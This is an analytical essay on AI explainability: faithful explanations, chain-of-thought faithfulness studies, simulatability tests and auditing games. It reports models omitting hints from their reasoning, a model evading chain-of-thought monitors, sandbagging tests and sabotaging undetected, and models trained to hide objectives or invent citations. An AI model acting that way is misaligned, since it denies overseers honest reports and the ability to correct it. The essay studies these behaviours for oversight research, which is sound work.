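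Explainers can also make a false claim true by weakening it. Suppose the bank switches to a neural network and finds that the network's decisions match its old formula for about 95 applicants in 100. The bank would be wrong to say that the network applies the formula, but it could truthfully report how often the two agree. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly recommend that researchers ask for which models, tasks or inputs a method is faithful enough to be useful, instead of asking whether it is faithful without exception.

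A refused applicant can't tell from the weaker claim whether she is one of the five exceptions. If she is, advice based on the formula about what she should change may well be wrong.

An incomplete explanation can also leave people with false beliefs even if every word of it is true. Shahvisi gives the example of explaining why women, rather than men, tend to wear makeup by saying that women are generally more concerned about being regarded as beautiful. She grants that this explanation may be both correct and good in Achinstein's sense. But it stops too early, and the listener may conclude that the concern is part of women's nature. If the listener keeps asking why, a well-informed speaker will eventually have to talk about how society treats women. So even if the reply from omission shows that the explainer said nothing false, the audience may still draw false conclusions.

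### True enough

Others drop the requirement that an explanation be true, though Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, drops it only in part. He accepts that an explanation in the traditional philosophical sense must be true, and he thinks nobody can give a true one for an opaque model's individual decisions. But he thinks people can understand without a true explanation, and that XAI should aim for understanding.

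Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea that a scientific model can be "true enough". Such a model may be roughly true, wrong only in respects that don't matter for the purpose, or wrong only about cases nobody cares about. Páez compares this to a subway map, which changes the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels to make the network easier to follow, but must have the right lines, stations and intersections. A passenger can use the map to plan her changes, but it may mislead her about whether she could walk to the next station. The philosopher Will Fleisher defends post-hoc explanations of AI on similar grounds, as idealised models that misrepresent a system but still help people understand it.

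Many philosophers who allow idealisation elsewhere still require truth when someone wants to understand why a particular event happened. Páez discusses Duncan Pritchard's example of someone who believes that vandals burned their house down, when the cause was faulty wiring. That person doesn't understand why the house burned down. Páez counters with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a bridge collapse. Newton's theory is strictly speaking false, but it would be odd to say that this alone prevents the engineer from understanding the collapse.

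The two examples are compatible, however. Newton's errors are far too small to matter for a bridge, and the engineer's diagnosis, say that a corroded joint gave way, may be true, whereas the homeowner has the cause wrong. Páez himself mentions a moderate position on which only the central claims have to be true, and both examples fit it. With the chatbot that misread randomNum, an engineer could describe the effect of the parameter names very roughly and still help the programmer understand the error. If the names had nothing to do with the error, the explanation would fail however much idealisation was allowed.

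Páez acknowledges that the simplified models he proposes can give people false assurance that they understand a system, so he requires the models to be as faithful as possible, with their limits fully disclosed. Users need to know which inputs a simplified model is reliable for. A printed map can meet this requirement with a note that it is not to scale. This is harder for a neural network, because often nobody knows where the simplified model is wrong.

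### Using a model people can read

Rudin accepts the argument's conclusion that no explanation of an opaque model can be both simple and true, and argues that organisations should therefore use models people can read. The bank's formula shows the appeal of this, because anyone can check the refusal by hand and there is no separate, simpler account that might differ from the program.

The loss of accuracy may also be small. Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* describes short lists of if-then rules that Letham, Rudin and two colleagues built in 2015 to classify patients by stroke risk. Doctors could use the lists about as easily as their existing scoring systems. The lists performed about as well as one standard machine-learning method and not substantially worse than two others.

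Besold and Uckelman were less optimistic in 2018. They thought that readable methods generally performed worse than deep learning, sometimes so much worse that they could no longer do the task satisfactorily. How much accuracy we lose by using a readable model has to be settled task by task, and the stroke result shows that the loss can be very small. We don't have that choice for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody has built a readable model that can hold a conversation about an animation script.

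Jacovi and Goldberg add that someone has to check the claim that a model is readable. Many researchers used to regard attention, the part of a language model that sets how strongly it draws on each word of a text, as a built-in explanation of the model's output. Later studies cast doubt on whether attention weights were faithful. Even a readable model guarantees only that a correct explanation is available. As the EU Court recognised in its ruling on credit scores, a person can receive the exact formula and still not understand the decision.

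### Four conditions, tested on the loan

Besold and Uckelman look for a standard between strict truth and mere satisfaction. On their account, a system's output is an effective explanation for a user if it meets four conditions, each of them necessary:

- Communicative effectiveness: the user understands the explanation and its consequences well enough to deal with the system better afterwards.
- Accuracy sufficiency: the explanation is accurate enough for the context, though it may give up some accuracy to be easier to follow.
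- Truth sufficiency: it is true enough, though perhaps not perfectly true.
- Epistemic satisfaction: the user feels that her search for an explanation is over.

They don't say exactly how accuracy differs from truth. One could take accuracy to mean fit with the program and truth to mean fit with the world, which differed when the bank's records were outdated. The table uses these meanings to apply the conditions to five letters the bank might send. A clerk made up the explanation in the last letter; the formula ignores how long anyone has been in a job.

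| What the bank writes | Effective | Accurate | True | Satisfying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The algorithm returned a no." | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The formula, with nothing else | Partly | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Her score, her figures and the cut-off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The same letter, but with an outdated debt | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "You have not been in your job long enough." | No | No | No | Yes |

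The conditions sort most of the letters sensibly. Besold and Uckelman discuss a case close to the "no" letter and compare it to telling a child that she can't have more candy "because I said so". The invented letter fails them even though the applicant is content with it.

The letter with the outdated debt is a harder case. It exposes the bank's mistake, but it isn't an effective explanation by these conditions, because it contains a false statement about the applicant and leaves her with a new question. Of the four conditions, satisfaction seems the weakest, because an explanation that exposes a mistake ought to make people ask further questions. It also means that a perfect letter fails if a stubborn applicant refuses to be satisfied. Besold and Uckelman accept something like this, since they hold that nobody can determine for someone else whether a statement explains, but a regulator could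 hardly apply such a standard.

They also leave open how much truth is enough, though they call the question important. For example, they don't consider the belief that Zeus throws thunderbolts a very good explanation of thunder because it is so far from the truth, even though it gives believers an answer and something to do about it, which is to make a sacrifice.

In the loan case, the size of the error in an explanation matters less than what it leads the applicant to do. The real formula takes off 0.3 points for every $1,000 of debt. Suppose a clerk rounds this to a third of a point. The applicant has 20 points from her income and needs 8, so she can lose 12, and she works out that she must bring her debts down to 12 ÷ ⅓ = 36, or $36,000. She repays $4,000 more than necessary and gets the loan. If the clerk says "a quarter of a point" instead, she will aim for 12 ÷ ¼ = 48, or $48,000.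 She then scores 20 − 14.4 = 5.6, and the bank refuses her again. Both figures are slightly wrong, but only the second misleads her about what to do. An explanation is perhaps true enough for a given purpose if its audience will draw the right conclusions for that purpose.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People often read this text as the model's reasons, though it isn't quite a self-explanation because it comes before the answer. Some researchers don't insist that reasons given in words be faithful. Páez reports that Ehsan and colleagues proposed in 2018 that AI systems should give rationalisations, because people also invent plausible reasons on the spot and we accept these as some insight into their minds. Besold and Uckelman disagree, writing that we know people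 are good at inventing reasons for their decisions and generally don't count these as adequate explanations.

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They slanted their prompts toward certain answers, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the answers in the worked examples in a pattern. The models' answers shifted in the direction of the slant, but their chains of thought didn't mention it. Those models were much weaker than today's, but researchers still use the design.

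In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, as Young recounts. They inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The measure is

acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose chain of thought admits using the hint ÷ all influenced answers.

When hints changed the models' answers, the chain of thought mentioned this 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that left it out were longer than those that included it, so greater length did not indicate faithfulness. Further training that rewarded only the outcome improved the rates modestly and then stopped helping. When such training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its chain of thought mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the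 time.

Young extended the test to twelve models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. One kind of hint was an answer suggested by the user, and another was information that the model should not have had. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The rate at which the chains of thought acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. For hints that appealed to agreement with the user, the rate across all the models was only 53.9 per cent.

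The difference in how often the models' reasoning and their final answers acknowledged the hint was larger still. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

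These percentages are inexact because they depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that came from the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance would predict. The rates of 25 and 89.9 per cent come from different studies of different models, so they don't prove that reasoning models in general have become more faithful.

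Researchers also disagree about what the rates measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This resembles the point that leaving something out isn't asserting a falsehood, and whether it helps depends on the contrast in the question. Suppose a model answers B when the user suggests B, and A otherwise. If someone asks how the model got from the question to B, the written steps may be a fair account of its route. But if she asks why it answered B rather than A, an account that omits the suggestion doesn't answer her, because the suggestion made the difference. Some texts also contain false statements. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models denied seeing any hint in a question while demonstrably using it.

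Even an unfaithful chain of thought may give a monitor enough to spot bad behaviour. Developers therefore also ask how monitorable a model is, meaning roughly how well someone who reads its chain of thought can catch it doing something wrong. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in a test without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text.

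Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can leave out of its chain of thought on request, not how often its ordinary chains of thought are unfaithful. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did. Still, the results weaken the case for treating a chain of thought with no signs of misconduct as proof that the model behaved well, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that examine more than the chain of thought.

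### What the audience comes to believe

Suppose a student tells a chatbot that she thinks the answer to a question is B. The chatbot also answers B, and its chain of thought gives a page of convincing reasons that don't mention her suggestion. Before reading them, she thought there was a 30% chance that the chatbot was simply following her. If she assumes that a chain of thought mentions everything that influenced the answer, she will now lower that to zero and treat the reply as an independent second opinion.

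Her conclusion would be far too strong. If a model admits to such an influence only 25 per cent of the time, and never admits to one that didn't exist, the probability that it followed her is still

(0.3 × 0.75) ÷ (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.24.

Because the explanation didn't mention the influence, she should have lowered her probability that it was present from 0.30 to 0.24. If the model's explanations mentioned the influence 90 per cent of the time when it was present, her probability should have fallen to about 0.04, and her trust would have been much closer to reasonable. How much an audience may conclude from an omission therefore depends on how often the model's explanations mention an influence that is present, which the audience can't learn from the explanation itself.

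Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that she takes to reflect the program's reasoning. If the explanation is unfaithful, she wrongly believes she knows why the program made its prediction and has no reason to keep asking, whereas without an explanation she would have known that she didn't know. They also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts tended to trust the faithfulness of explanations too much.

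A false explanation also changes what people expect in other cases. The loan applicant who reads that she hasn't been in her job long enough now assumes that banks care about this, which she had never thought about before. She turns down a better-paid position, leaves her debts as they are, and applies again a year later. Her score is still 5, whether or not the clerk meant to mislead her. She could not have told from the letter that the explanation was false, and her second application was the first test of it.

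## Predicting behaviour as a test of understanding

The applicant turned down a better-paid job because of a false letter. If someone had asked her to predict the bank's decision in a few other cases and checked her answers, she would have learned sooner that something was wrong. Asking whether she understood the refusal wouldn't have helped, because she thought she did.

People often overestimate how well they understand the way things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, in which participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as zips and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, participants rated their understanding lower. This overconfidence, known as the illusion of explanatory depth, was greater for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national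 capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, one likely cause is that people mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A loan officer who has worked with a scoring program for years could easily make this mistake. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may think they know things they would have to look up or ask an AI about, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

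In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether people who read explanations of an AI system overestimate how well they understand it. Participants played private lenders on an invented lending platform. They saw 16 loan requests, each with a program's prediction of whether the borrower would default. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower contributed to the prediction, measured by its Shapley value. The program combined the votes of 100 decision trees, too many for anyone to follow. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 online. Participants felt they understood the program less well after the researchers tested their understanding. Chromik and colleagues had expected this, partly because Shapley values don't show how facts about a borrower interact. Someone who sees that a bad credit record counted heavily against three borrowers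 may conclude that it always does, although it might hardly matter for a fourth.

A person who rates her understanding lower after an examination is still giving her own opinion of it. Researchers have to give her a task to find out what she understands.

### Uplift

The usual task is to predict what the model would do on a changed input. An explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how well it lets its audience do this. Since people can guess some of the answers without any explanation, the quantity of interest is the uplift:

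uplift = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the procedure in two phases. In the first, the predictor, a person or a program, sees the original input, the model's answer to it and a changed input, then predicts the model's answer to the changed input. In the second, the predictor also receives the explanation and predicts again.

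Before reading any explanation, the applicant who earns $40,000, owes $50,000 and has been in her job for a year might think that almost any improvement would have got her the loan. The table shows what she would predict for four changes without an explanation, after a letter that gives her score and how her income and debts contributed to it, and after the false letter about her job.

| Change | Bank's decision | No explanation | Letter with figures | Letter about her job |
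|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts of $40,000 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Debts of $45,000 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Income of $46,000 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Ten years in her job | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Correct predictions | | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The letter with the figures has an uplift of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The letter about her job satisfied her, but its uplift is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so she would have predicted better without it.

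The same method can expose a false reason in a model's chain of thought. Karvonen and colleagues asked a language model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* came first in the list, the model picked it in 30 of 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. A reader who took this as the reason for the choice would expect the model to pick the show wherever it appeared in the list, but the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses when it came last.

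### Tests on people, and explanations that give away the answer

In 2017, the computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a framework for this kind of testing. They distinguished evaluations in which people do the real task the explanation is for, evaluations in which people do a simplified task, and evaluations without people. They described two simplified tasks in which a person works out how a model behaves. In forward simulation, the person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the original output and says how the input must change for the model to give a different one.

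In forward simulation, a person can answer correctly without understanding the model if the explanation gives away the model's output. LIME, for instance, reports its own estimate of the output along with the weights, so a person can copy that estimate. Researchers call this leakage, and Hase and Bansal (2020) set out to remove it in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Three earlier studies had used the same examples for the explanations and the test.

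In their counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal supplied the edited inputs and asked people to predict the outputs, which is easier to do at scale than collecting people's own edits. Leakage can affect this kind of test too. If the bank's letter adds that the applicant would have qualified with debts of $40,000, she can copy the answer to the first row of the table from the letter.

Hase and Bansal took four precautions in their forward test. They explained one set of examples and tested people on another. They measured accuracy before people had seen any explanations. They included equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so that nobody could do well just by knowing the true answer. They made people predict every case, since otherwise a method could look good by covering only a few easy ones.

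Their participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, who gave more than 2,100 responses. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw explanations from one of five methods. LIME raised their accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71 per cent. A method that showed the most similar example the model had learned raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from an average of 63 per cent.

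These were the only two statistically significant results among the twenty comparisons that Hase and Bansal tabulated, and chance alone would produce about one. But the margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The study is better evidence that ratings are a poor substitute for tests. Students gave some of their highest ratings to explanations that combined several methods, but these did not clearly improve their predictions. In general, explanations with higher ratings did not seem to help more in the counterfactual test.

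In 2023 Chen and colleagues applied the same kind of counterfactual test to the explanations that language models give in words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that this test measured accuracy only when predictors had the explanation, so a predictor with a good score might have done as well without it. They also use an example from the 2023 paper to show how a changed input can differ too much from the original. A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1. Predicting whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill requires knowing the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

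### Finding behaviours worth explaining

Most tests of this kind on language models have used behaviours that researchers arranged in advance, for instance by planting a hint in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues wanted behaviours whose causes nobody knew beforehand, like the error about randomNum. They built a pipeline, called CHIVE, that finds and tests them automatically:

1. The model under study answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times.
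2. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30 per cent of the time. For each behaviour it writes a yes-or-no question that one response is enough to answer, such as whether the response puts the top of the range at or near `max`. The wording stays fixed from then on.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find out what drives the behaviour. The model answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and a separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every response.
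4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. The evaluation keeps investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

Each investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigator. It produced an explanation in words and a set of measured rates, and Karvonen and colleagues based their test only on the rates. They turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had moved it by at most 15. They left out edits with effects in between because, with 30 responses, chance could have put such an edit on either side of the 30-point threshold.

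Gemma misstated the range of randomNum about 87 per cent of the time with the original prompt. By these thresholds, the edits to that prompt fall into the following groups.

| Edit to the prompt | Rate of the error | Claim that the edit matters |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameters `a` and `b` | 3% | True |
| Rename them `range` and `offset` | 20% | True |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% | Left out |
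| Rename them `upper` and `lower` | 57% | Left out |
| Add a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | False |

The false claims are plausible. Many programmers would have expected the comment to prevent the error, and the investigator had thought each edit worth trying.

Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims if the proposed cause was vague, if the edit changed several things at once, or if the result didn't recur when they repeated the experiment. These filters would exclude the example of the heroine who is sometimes named Sarah and sometimes Anna. To prevent leakage, the model that described each edit was not shown its effect. For Gemma, 1,294 claims remained.

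### No uplift from reading activations

The predictor in the main experiment was Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than the ones it predicted. It read the conversation and a claim, then gave a probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools, up to five times. The first was an activation oracle, which it could ask questions about a passage. The other two were a natural-language autoencoder, which returned descriptions, and a sparse autoencoder, which returned lists of active features. With either autoencoder, the predictor could choose up to 32 places in the text at a time.

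The score in the table below is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The model under study is Gemma-3-27B.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
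| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn this result, but the tools still didn't help when they varied the number of consultations and the number of places in the text, restored the claims they had filtered out, or repeated the test on a second model and on a model that reasons before it answers. Nor did the tools help after Claude Fable 5 spent a night improving the instructions for each one.

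The tools did affect the predictor's estimates. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stressed that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that write text from models that don't, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

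In another case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. A user had asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of an unrelated function. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the descriptions were about famous streamers. The predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference, although without the tool it had leaned slightly the other way.

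Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 true claims to see why the tools didn't help overall. A language model checked every description the predictor had requested for an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. It found such a statement for only 3 claims (0.6 per cent) and in 0.02 per cent of individual descriptions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but not that one depended on the other. Weaker clues appeared for 47 per cent of the true claims and 30 per cent of the false ones. Adding these clues to the information the predictor already had from the conversation improved its score by only 0.001.

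In the terms of van Fraassen's account of why-questions, the tools supplied the topic and some candidate answers but not the "because". Their output also made the predictor more likely to judge that an edit wouldn't matter. With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true ones.

### Explanations that help weak predictors and mislead strong ones

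The investigations can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, one about fifty times larger than the other, to answer yes or no to claims about their own behaviour. Both improved substantially and came close to Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. This doesn't show that the models learned to introspect, because in a further experiment, the smaller Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size trained on the same claims about one of them, and the model predicting its own behaviour did no better than the model predicting the other's.

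A yes-or-no answer is useful only to someone who already suspects a particular cause, so the researchers also trained the Qwen models to explain a behaviour in words, listing causes and the edits that would demonstrate each. They gave these explanations to five other models, from the fairly weak Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, and measured how much they improved each model's predictions. Explanations the Qwen models wrote before this training made no difference to any of the five. Those written after it helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse.

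The trained models had learned to name specific edits with great confidence, but they were often wrong. Their explanations could therefore help a less accurate predictor and harm a more accurate one. Suppose, for illustration, that the explanations point to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. A predictor that is right 60 per cent of the time by itself would gain 10 percentage points by following them, while one that is right 80 per cent of the time would lose 10 unless it could tell which explanations to ignore.

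An explanation's uplift therefore depends on its audience. If researchers had tested the trained explanations only on weak models, they would have reported a success.

### When self-explanations do help

Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable result earlier in the year. They asked 18 language models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave, and to explain them. The questions came mostly from tables of data about real people. They paired each question with another entry that differed in at most two features, giving 7,000 pairs. Five other models then predicted the original model's answer for the second entry, with and without its explanation for the first.

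Because a predictor that is already right 90 per cent of the time can gain at most 10 points, they also divided the uplift by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5 to about 82 per cent. This is a normalised gain of about 35 per cent, meaning 35 per cent of the possible improvement. Every model's explanations helped on average, with normalised gains from 11 to 37 per cent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar two-phase experiment with both human and machine predictors, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too.

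Between 6 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, did much worse than the average, leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car had to go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, when the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

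Part of the gain may also depend little on how a model reached its decision. Without an explanation, the predictors too often predicted that the answer would change. Qwen3-32B, one of the predictors, did so in 39 per cent of the cases in which the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 20 per cent. Almost any sensible defence of the original answer might have had some of this effect. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell only from 36 to 32 per cent. The model's own explanations were consistently better, but most of the gain remained when the explanations came from a model that had no access to how the decision was made.

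Karvonen and colleagues, however, found no uplift from the self-explanations they tested before training. They suggest that this is because the tasks differ, which seems the best explanation. A patient's record has perhaps a dozen labelled features, so an explanation that names the two or three that mattered covers much of what a predictor needs. A long conversation about an animation script has far more features, and the explanation may not mention the one that changes. The investigator also chose behaviours because they were unexpected, and many of them were mistakes. A model that gets a range wrong because of a parameter's name may defend its arithmetic when someone asks why it gave that answer.

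Even in the more favourable study, the normalised gain varied widely between tasks. It averaged 43 per cent on a diabetes dataset but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse.

The strength of the predictors explains less. Uplift did shrink from about 12 points for Qwen3-32B to 5 for Gemini 3 Flash, which was right more often to begin with, but in Karvonen and colleagues' study the untrained explanations helped neither weak nor strong predictors.

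### Barometers and storms

An explanation of a model could help people predict what the model will do without telling them why, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. For example, someone who hears that a bank refuses most applicants under thirty can predict many of its decisions, even if its formula ignores age.

Whether a test detects this depends on which new cases it uses. If it draws other applicants from the same population, the remark about age will have a positive uplift, because the young applicants will tend to have low incomes and large debts. If it changes only the refused applicant's age, to 45, anyone who relies on the remark will expect an approval, but the bank will still refuse her. CHIVE uses edits of this second kind, which is why Karvonen and colleagues removed claims about edits that changed several things at once. The objection is much weaker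 against such a test.

Correct predictions are weaker evidence for claims about a model's inner workings. Suppose a bank's letter explains its decisions with a points formula, but its program looks them up in a table. The points would describe nothing in the program, yet a reader could still use them to predict every decision correctly. Mayne and colleagues accept that better prediction doesn't by itself confirm that an explanation contains the model's true criteria, and Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation, for their purposes, as a claim about behaviour rather than about internal computation or training. Prediction is therefore a good test for an applicant who wants to know what the decision depended on, but an engineer who wants to know the mechanism needs further evidence.

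Zero uplift doesn't always mean that the explanation is bad. The audience may already have known its content. Opus 4.8, for example, often seems to have inferred the cause from the conversation. The behaviour may also be partly random. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would achieve a normalised gain of only 78 per cent.

### Why not simply run the changed input?

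An auditor who wants to know whether renaming the parameters would prevent the error can rename them and run the prompt again, so she doesn't need a prediction. Karvonen and colleagues concede this, and add that doing well on their test is therefore not useful in itself. They had to bar predictors from changing the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment.

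The objection doesn't apply to every audience. A loan applicant can't submit fifty versions of her application to the bank, so for her the explanation should provide a correct prediction.

For researchers with full access, the test is a proxy. Developers most want to use activation-reading tools on questions whose answers they can't check any other way, such as whether a model has recognised a safety test without saying so. Editing the prompt can't settle this, and nobody knows how far to trust the tools' output. Karvonen and colleagues therefore propose trying the tools on questions of the same form, about why a model did something odd, whose answers can be checked. A tool that does well on these deserves somewhat more trust on questions that can't be checked, while failure is a reason to doubt it.

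This proxy is reasonable only to the extent that the two kinds of question are alike, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. In their test, the cause is always something in the prompt, which the predictor can read. But a model may internally represent that it is being tested without any sign of this in the conversation, and a tool that only identifies that representation could then add a great deal. The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, where the planted behaviour often leaves traces that are absent from the prompt. The negative result counts most strongly against using the tools to decide which visible feature of a prompt caused a behaviour.

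Defenders of the tools sometimes say that they are meant to suggest causes, which researchers can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a puzzling behaviour, such as answering an English prompt in Russian. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training ended before the cases were published, and asked each model ten times per case for five possible causes. For every case, each model listed the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts.

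## Whether explanations help auditors

The older Claude models could guess the causes of those puzzling behaviours because someone had described the behaviours to them. An auditor often has no such description. Suppose a chatbot gives sound advice on most subjects but favours one country's interests when it discusses foreign policy. The auditor will see no odd output to ask about until she raises that subject. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a strong language model rarely needs more than 10 to 100 guesses to get roughly the right cause of a given behaviour, but they accept that finding an unknown behaviour is a different task. Researchers can measure whether a tool helps auditors find such behaviours only if the researchers already know what the behaviours are.

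### The auditing game

In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and usually also train the model not to admit to it. Auditors who don't know what the behaviour is then examine the model and try to identify it.

The auditor wins the game only by naming the planted behaviour, so an explanation's success doesn't depend on how enlightening it feels. Researchers measure a tool by its uplift, comparing the success rates of auditors who have it with those of similar auditors who don't, because auditors can find some behaviours without any tool. For example, a model trained to flatter its users will flatter the auditor too, and she will probably notice this unaided. In Nyrup and Robinson's terms, the game specifies both the audience and the inference that the explanation should make possible.

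In 2025 Marks and colleagues had four teams of people audit a language model with a hidden objective. The model tried to get high scores from the reward model, a program that rates answers during training, and the researchers had trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), the teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, whose active features helped reveal the objective.

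This result shows that people can win the game, but four teams are too few to tell how much any one tool contributed. Conversation alone isn't always enough to win. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones deliberately underperforming in tests.

Games with people are also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. In 2025, Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by having AI agents audit the model that Marks and colleagues had built. But a tool may do well on one model for reasons that don't apply to others.

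### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of games. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's language model, each to have one of 14 behaviours. One behaviour is inventing citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety, and another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it and with documents that describe it. They then applied either a weaker or a stronger form of training against confessing, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

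The auditor is a program built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model under audit, and in most conditions it has one other tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if another language model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. It audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each tool, so every percentage in the table summarises 896 runs.

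| What the investigator had besides chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
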